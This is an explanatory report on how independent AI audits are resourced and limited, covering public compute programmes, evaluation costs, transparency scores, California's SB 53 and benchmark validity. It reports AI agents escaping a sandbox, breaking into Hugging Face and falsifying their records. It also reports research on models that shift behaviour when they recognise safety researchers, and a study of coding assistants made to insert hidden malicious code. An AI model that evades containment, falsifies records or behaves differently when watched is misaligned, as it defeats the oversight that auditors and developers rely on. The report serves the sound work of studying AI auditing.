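Outside researchers need computing power for three purposes. They buy queries from the company to test a closed model, which runs only on machines its maker controls. Extra queries can sometimes make up for not being able to see inside the model, but someone has to pay for them. Researchers need chips to run and inspect an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and many more chips to retrain a large model, for instance to find out whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

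The United States and Britain both run programmes that give researchers free use of computing power. The programmes exist mainly to speed up science, so people who want to test AI models compete for computing time with people who study crop pests or nuclear fusion.

### The American programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), but NSF is now making the programme permanent. NSF reports that the programme had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026.

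Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR. They cannot spend the money on research or hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The computing power comes from machines the government already funds and from company gifts. Nvidia pledged $24 million worth of computing and Microsoft $20 million in credits. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million GPU-hours, enough to run 114 GPUs for a year.

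*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally funded machines open to applicants in January 2026. Together they had about 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, which dates from 2022, and about 2,100 older Nvidia chips. Running day and night for a year, these chips would supply about 30 million GPU-hours. Researchers asked for nearly 100 million in roughly the pilot's first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, one of NAIRR's nonprofit partners. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, but the machines also have other users, so the shortage looks real.

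The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for expanding NAIRR, and a bipartisan bill would write it into law, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*. But the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by nearly 55%, although it keeps AI as a priority, according to Harvard Office of Federal Relations' *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

Researchers at American universities and nonprofits of any size can apply, and some companies may qualify. Most of the machines are open to foreign citizens who work in the United States, unlike the research job that CAISSI advertised. Applicants write a proposal of less than three pages, and at least two experts review it. Applicants hear back within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access. A smaller "start-up" allocation takes about two weeks to approve.

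Some of the conditions suit scientists better than auditors. Researchers must make their results public, which an auditor with a confidentiality agreement may be unable to do. The committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources, so a team that wants OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models may have to show its plans to OpenAI. Applicants can keep their proposals from the companies only if they ask only for government-funded machines.

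### The British programme

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has a clearer budget and newer machines. The government will have invested more than £350 million in AIRR's two main computers by 2030, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a guide from UKRI, the public body that funds British research. The science department, DSIT (2026), has also committed over £1 billion to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

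Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation chips, four times as many as the federally funded machines on NAIRR's list. Zenith, in Cambridge, replaced an older computer in the programme in October 2026. The chip comparison slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because American researchers can also apply for time on the Energy Department's supercomputers.

Applicants must be based in Britain and can come from universities, companies or public bodies. Small and medium-sized firms have their own route, Rapid Access, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The largest allocations come through occasional competitions. *AI open access call* (2026) describes the latest, which closed in July 2026 and offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

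| Route | Computing time | To use within | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up | Enough to test one machine | 3 months | About 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research | Depends on the project | 12 months | Up to 3 months, plus 1 to 3 weeks |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | About a month |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | No fixed time |
| AIRR open call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |

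Britain grants computing time faster, but an auditor with a deadline can't count on getting it. When there are more good applications than chips, UKRI chooses partly by lottery, and on the Gateway route it favours people who haven't used the machines before. On the open call, it can pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

Neither British route pays for staff. Businesses also have to put in their own money, because the free computing can make up only part of a project's cost, up to 70% for a small firm doing industrial research.

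### How much goes to testing and safety

Neither NSF nor UKRI gives a figure for testing or safety work in its descriptions of these programmes, so the share is hard to estimate.

Safety was prominent when NAIRR began. NSF planned to start with research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and the first 35 projects included work on AI safety and on detecting deepfakes, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The current list of goals puts science and innovation first and "interpretability, security and trust" last. Testing still qualifies, and Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models for security and trust as an example.

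Two of the five projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* come close to auditing. Researchers in Louisiana tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. A group at Northeastern University is building the National Deep Inference Fabric, through which other researchers will be able to study the internal workings of large language models. A shared service like this could save each team from setting up its own copy of a model. But NSF chose the five projects as showpieces, so they are weak evidence of what the other 800 are like.

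Testing probably gets less computing power in Britain, at least on the largest scale. The priorities for the open call were engineering biology, fusion, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The Gateway route accepts benchmarking and work on bias or resistance to attack, but assessors also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies.

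### What an evaluation costs

In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. That sounds cheap, but one run proves little, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

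Here p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For a model that succeeds half the time, at $168 a run, more certainty costs this much:

| Runs | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | $4,200 |
| 100 | 0.05 | $16,800 |
| 400 | 0.025 | $67,200 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | $420,000 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs and four times the money. The actual cost could be higher, because $168 is a median and a few very long runs would raise the average above that.

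Comparing models costs even more. On "The Last Ones", the easier network that NIST and UK AISI used in July, the two best models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The standard error of each rate is about 0.15, so these results don't show which model is better. If the true rates were 60% and 70%, testers would need about 180 runs of each model for the difference to be twice its standard error. At $168 a run, the 360 runs would cost about $60,000.

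The formula also understates the uncertainty when a model succeeds on every attempt. With p = 1 it gives a standard error of zero, but a model that succeeds only 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts.

For one test of one model, people probably cost more than queries. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so 100 runs cost about as much as two and a half weeks of one person's time, and somebody has to build the simulated network first. But for an audit that covers many risks, twenty tests of 100 runs each would cost $336,000 at this price, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire limited audit.

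### Free credits from companies

AI companies and cloud providers give researchers free credits for queries or computing time. OpenAI promised NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, according to NSF. At $168 a run, the full amount would pay for about 5,950 runs, or nearly fifteen tests of 400 runs each. Anthropic gave ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model, but that doesn't help people who want to test Claude. Britain's AIRR lends only chips, which don't help researchers test a closed model.

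Credits let researchers do work they could not otherwise afford, but the companies can stop giving them, and the terms are vague. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published terms of the main programmes. None offers long-term access that renews automatically. Researchers have to apply again for each project or once their credits run out, and OpenAI grants more at its discretion. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

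Short-term support makes it hard to follow a model through its updates, as an auditor should. IrokoBench, a test of language models in 17 African languages, drew on five separate short-term sources of money and computing. AfroBench, a similar test covering 64 languages, has a smaller version designed to be affordable for others to run.

Researchers who rely on a company's credits may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. The team behind Uhura, another African-language test, used free credits from OpenAI to evaluate models that included OpenAI's own, and several co-authors worked for the company. The team published independently, and Adan and colleagues describe no case among the projects they studied in which a company withdrew credits over a bad result. The evidence is only that the terms would allow a company to retaliate. Still, the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring,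 because researchers who avoid awkward questions leave no record of doing so.

Giving the credits to a public programme helps because outside experts then choose the projects, but researchers still depend on the donors. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed cloud computing from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Nvidia's contribution had been the largest computing gift with a stated value. Gifts from companies that rent out chips but don't build models, such as Voltage Park, are safer for auditors because these companies have less to lose from a critical report.

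### Who decides what to test

Adan and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 because they think that counting chips and credits misses part of the problem. They ask four things about any evaluation: who has power over it, on what terms the evaluators get access to resources, whether those resources are adequate, and how independent the evaluators are. They divide power into two parts. One is deciding what to test and how to score it. The other is controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the work needs. An evaluator can have either without the other:

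| Name in the framework | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI, Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

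They applied this to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. Four were extractive, five were dependent and three were independent within tight limits. Only two had a high degree of independence. Sunbird AI ran a speech-recognition study on about 20 GPU-hours, which a charitable foundation paid for. A group of South African universities used its own computers and some paid cloud services to build a test of how well models recognise sentiment in tweets. Projects that designed their own tests but ran them on other people's resources never got beyond partial independence.

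Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is weaker than it looks, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat the tests. There are also too few African cases for statistical analysis.

The second set of evidence, from three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, is more informative. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff could have spotted the errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scorers.

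Poverty alone doesn't explain this division of labour. Canada took part in two exercises and, like Kenya, isn't recorded as having run a model in either. The documents don't show whether the Canadians wanted to run models, so they may have agreed to do something else.

The framework probably makes grants look safer than they are. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as a resource the evaluator controls, on the grounds that the funder can't withdraw it at will, but treat company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Yet NSF cancelled many grants from April 2025 onwards, including some for detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive. Still, a government usually has less reason than the developer to mind what an evaluator finds out about a model.

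### Money, chips or permission

Money limits university groups and small nonprofits more than permission does when they want to run ordinary tests by querying closed models. A hundred runs at $168 may cost more than a doctoral student can spend. Well-funded auditors are limited more by what companies allow. METR has tens of millions of dollars, but that does not entitle it to a version of a model without safeguards, or to keep its account if the company objects to its work. Even CAISSI's testers need the companies' consent to attack safeguards.

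Permission is rarely a problem for researchers studying open-weight models. Their main limit is access to chips, which public programmes can greatly improve. The main runs of Goyal and colleagues' experiment, for example, would fit into one British Gateway allocation. The largest models need more computing power. The weights alone of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, or about 16 with some working space. With 16 chips, the allocation's 10,000 GPU-hours would last 26 days, enough for a careful study but not for continuous monitoring.

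The computing power needed to retrain an open model depends on how much of the training the researchers want to repeat. A little fine-tuning fits within a small allocation. Training a large model again from an early stage, to see which data caused a certain behaviour, could use up the largest British allocation, which is equivalent to 160 chips working for a year. The supply of chips limits this work, and so do the priorities of the officials who allocate them, since an auditor would have to present the work as AI for science.

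Retraining a closed model requires the developer's permission. Even with all of Isambard-AI, an auditor couldn't retrain GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI handed over the weights or agreed to do the training itself.

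## What companies make public about their models

Auditors need to know what to look for before they request access to a company's model or estimate how much computing power an audit will take, and they learn this mostly from what the company has published. If a company lists the dangers it tested its model for, auditors can see which dangers it left out. If it has made a public promise, such as never releasing a model above a certain risk level, they can check whether it kept that promise. When several companies publish the same kinds of information, auditors can see which company is unusual and deserves a closer look.

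### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published it three times since October 2023, most recently in December 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 questions, worth one point each. Thirty-four are about what went into the model, such as training data, chips and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risk tests and safeguards. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse.

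The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers collected public information themselves, using AI agents to help search and checking every item by hand. They also discussed the results with companies, which could improve their disclosures.

The Index counts every question equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing its risk thresholds. Auditors will therefore learn more from the separate answers than from the total score. The Index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company with a dangerous model could score 100.

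### Scores from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The latest average overstates how open the best-known developers are. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. The other ten companies averaged about 30. Among them, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

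The fall from 58 to 41 is partly due to changes in method. This edition was the first to change the questions (Stanford University, 2025), and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

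The 2024 average may have been unusually high. Every company in that edition submitted a report, and these reports gave new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company. If each of those answers earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, the same as in 2025. The comparison is rough because the questions differ between the two editions, but it suggests that companies disclosed more in 2024 mainly because they were asked to.

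Still, some companies did become more secretive. Amazon lost only 2 points between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All four faced the same new questions, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain such different losses. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its main model.

Wan and colleagues suspect that the large American developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one. That would explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle.

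### What companies disclose least

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that the 13 companies share little or nothing about environmental and social effects.

The lack of usage data makes it hard to choose what to test. If millions of people ask a model for medical advice and almost nobody uses it for legal work, auditors should spend their time on the medical answers, but usually only the company knows how people use the model.

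Test results are hard to interpret when companies don't disclose what was in the training data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 published test questions correctly, and 30 of the questions were in its training data. If it got all 30 right, it may have memorised them, and it scored only 50 out of 70, or 71%, on the rest. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses this overlap, so auditors can't correct the reported scores for it.

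Companies are more open about the results of their tests of models' abilities and risks, but they often leave out details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. Auditors often can't check the reported results without the company's help.

### What California requires companies to publish

The main legal remedy in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It took effect in January 2026, so the latest Index came too early to show its effects. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach".

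*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million), which must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

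When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. The report must also include basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It does not have to cover the four subjects that companies disclose least, so auditors would still lack information on training data and usage even if developers complied fully.

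Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

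### Checking OpenAI against its own framework

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. It had no special access and relied on OpenAI's own publications.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI's framework of May 2026 promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then published safety documents for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. It had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

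OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the new framework describes how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. A court might accept that, since it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed an earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex and called the wording of its older policy ambiguous.

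The accusation against OpenAI was possible because the company had made a specific promise. A company that promised only to "consider" the same four dangers would have been much harder to catch. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 leaves it "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". The law therefore has the same weakness that Brundage and colleagues saw in audits based on a company's own policy.

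### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count, and three of them require actual harm:

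| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

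The fourth kind doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the type of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. They point out that OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

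Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because when they wrote in July, no public evidence showed that the agents had hidden anything. The outside investigators have since found that some agents falsified their records, which makes deception easier to argue. But Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest part to prove. The break-in showed that the models were good at hacking, but it caused little financial loss and no injuries, far less than the mass harm the law describes.

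The state reached a firmer conclusion before the investigators published their findings. On 10 August, an official from its Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the state would not have learned much. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public might have learned nothing, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes submissions as confidential.

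OpenAI also did not have to publish a safety report on the model behind most of the attack, because it had not released that model. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential too.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of an incident, so their laws have the same gap. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York's earlier draft was even narrower because it counted only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. Many other countries have no incident-reporting rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting and 78 cases where a provision was missing.

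### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

Arnold and Llerena object that a company must establish too much before it has to report. Finding out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it is may take an investigation, and reports are meant to let the state decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt.

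OpenAI also wants SB 53 widened, although it opposed the bill before it passed. In August 2026 it asked California to cover models still in training or testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not an escape that stays inside the company's own network, which can be an early warning of something worse. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, suggested that tougher rules could hinder OpenAI's competitors. Even if they would, that is not a reason to reject a sensible rule.

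California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). The state's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can require a company to disclose far more than the short description in an incident report.

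### The Carnegie report on the law's first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. According to the guide, governments that regulate AI too early may get stuck with bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. It describes SB 53 as a response to this dilemma that is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify their claims.

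The Carnegie report calls the law a "critical first step" and says California still needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

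The events of 2026 suggest that California has relied much more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but gives it no power to inspect a model or demand a company's files. The Midas Project, which has no official role, made the most detailed public check of a company's compliance. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

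The first official figures on incidents are due after 1 January 2027, in a summary that combines the reports and leaves out company names. The law covers so few companies that officials may have to keep the summary vague to prevent readers from guessing which company an incident involved. A vague summary would be of little use to an auditor choosing what to test.

The Carnegie report also shows how few people work on these questions. Since finishing their work on it, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

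### The case for keeping some things secret

Some information is dangerous to publish, such as the exact method of an attack or a detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law partly because releasing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the sensitivity of risk information varies with the threat. A single rule for all of it would probably be too strict for some of it and too loose for the rest.

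Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of the next model.

Companies claim trade secrecy for more information than the evidence supports. IBM answered six questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that no other company did, and in 2023 at least one of the ten companies earned the point on 82 of the 100 questions. Most of this information is therefore not inherently secret. But a company with a leading model has more to lose than IBM from revealing how it chose its training data, so IBM's score doesn't prove that every company could disclose as much.

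Badly designed disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only what their risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, they can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them. Companies that volunteer information also attract more criticism than those that stay silent. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards, so its earlier silence did not mean that its models were under control.

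### Whether confidential access can replace publication

Companies could address these concerns by showing sensitive material to auditors in confidence and publishing less. This works well for information that is dangerous in itself, such as the steps of a successful attack, because the public needs only the overall result.

It works less well for everything else, because at present the company usually chooses the auditors. OpenAI would probably not have invited the Midas Project to examine its compliance. It did invite the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but it set the terms, and critics could object to the exclusion of earlier events only because OpenAI had made those events public.

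Confidential access also limits how many people can look for mistakes. Arnold and Llerena observe that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies publicly raised many of the most useful questions. A few auditors, however skilled, would be unlikely to think of them all.

Giving the information only to a government doesn't solve this problem. The agency needs staff who understand it and must be able to pass on the findings. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing companies' reports on internal use, even though the federal government may be best placed to act on them. Officials can also withhold results, as they did when CAISI stopped publishing reports on American models.

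But publication can't replace confidential access either. The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had published no risk tiers, but not whether the company had assessed the risks privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a company's reports can be hard to verify and suggests that outside evaluators could help. It also proposes that companies publish redacted versions of the summaries they already send to the state, which would take little extra work. An auditor with access to the full versions could check that the redactions hide only what the law allows. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text, but it doesn't provide for anyone to compare the two versions.

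## Whether current tests can support an audit verdict

Current tests are much better at finding faults in a model than at showing that it is safe. An auditor who knows what a company has promised must still test whether the model meets those promises. A favourable verdict assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does with customers, that the test measures what its name suggests, and that somebody has decided what score is good enough. Recent research gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

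### Models that recognise the person testing them

In August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, reported that models respond slightly differently depending on who appears to be using them. The researchers gave models identical tasks and changed only the supposed user's identity. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. The main tests ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the logged-in user's email address. The researchers put the identity in that address, in the name of the working folder and in a short memory file.

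Each identity got the same 100 or so questions in each of four tasks. The model had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an AI assistant's answer, or respond to a request that might or might not be harmful. The user's identity should make no difference to the first three. It arguably could to the last, since a safety researcher may have better reasons to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest. The table shows how the average for famous AI people differed from the average for the general public:

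| Measure | Shift for famous AI people |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4 percentage points |
| How often it reasoned before answering a borderline request | +10 percentage points |
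| Outright refusals | About the same |

These averages are small, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's stated confidence fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, the model was 7 points less suspicious of one person than of the general public and 14 points more suspicious of another. The people most likely to audit a model are among those it treats most unusually. Only 23 of the 280 identities were famous safety researchers, but they took eight of the top ten places when Zhong and colleagues ranked the identities by overall effect. One of the top two was Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

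The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. 22 of the models stated lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. No model stated significantly higher confidence to her. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked 45th. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect on one model and use the result to correct the scores of another.

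The effect is harder to spot in newer models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in older ones this text sometimes mentioned recognising the user. That happened in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, but in less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, even though their answers still shift. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63%. Reading the reasoning more carefully might not help, because most of the drop in Sonnet 5's confidence remained when the researchers switched its reasoning off. They also saw only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning, and an auditor with access to the full text could check whether these left out passing mentions of the user.

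The average effect would rarely change a verdict. In a test of 100 runs, the standard error can be 5 points, more than three times the average shift in confidence. The study also probably shows the effect near its strongest, because the researchers chose models and tasks that had responded in a pilot. The several tasks they dropped mostly had fairly objective answers, so a hacking test in which the model either breaks in or doesn't may be less affected. A model's stated confidence is also not the same as what it would do.

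The more serious worry is that a model could behave well for testers and badly for someone else. Zhong and colleagues found nothing that serious, but they note that many safety tests use invented names and companies, and so could miss behaviour that appears only with real, important users. Auditors can reduce the problem by repeating a test under several identities, though this takes more queries. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors should also sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of knowing that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right about unreleased models, which have no real use to sample. For a model already on the market, Chiodo's method seems a sensible addition.

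### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method. Its construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim people base on it. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of primary-school maths problems that its creators described as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A model that answers 95% of the problems correctly can probably do primary-school maths, unless it saw the questions in training. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind. The score is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score doesn't separate these skills.

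Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts checked what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one of these areas:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
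|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78% |
| Give evidence that they measure it | 53% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness", which an auditor might well want to measure. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

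The review covers academic benchmarks and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it offers little evidence about the private tests that frontier companies run for dangerous abilities. For most papers, only one expert did the main review, and when two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall findings.

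Safety tests can have the same weakness. Researchers testing whether AI systems admit to being AI had mostly asked them direct questions such as "Are you a robot?" The AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out, and only 31% said they would ask directly. When it put people's real questions to 23 models, the wording and context affected the answers more than the choice of model did. A test made up of direct questions could therefore produce a clear ranking of the models but be a poor predictor of their behaviour.

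Even a well-designed benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that people could ask. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST guidance from February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. If a model always answers the same 90 out of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 90%. If those questions are a random sample of a larger group, the standard error for the whole group is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the true figure probably lies between 84% and 96%. Auditors usually need the figure for the whole group, because customers also ask questions that aren't on the test.

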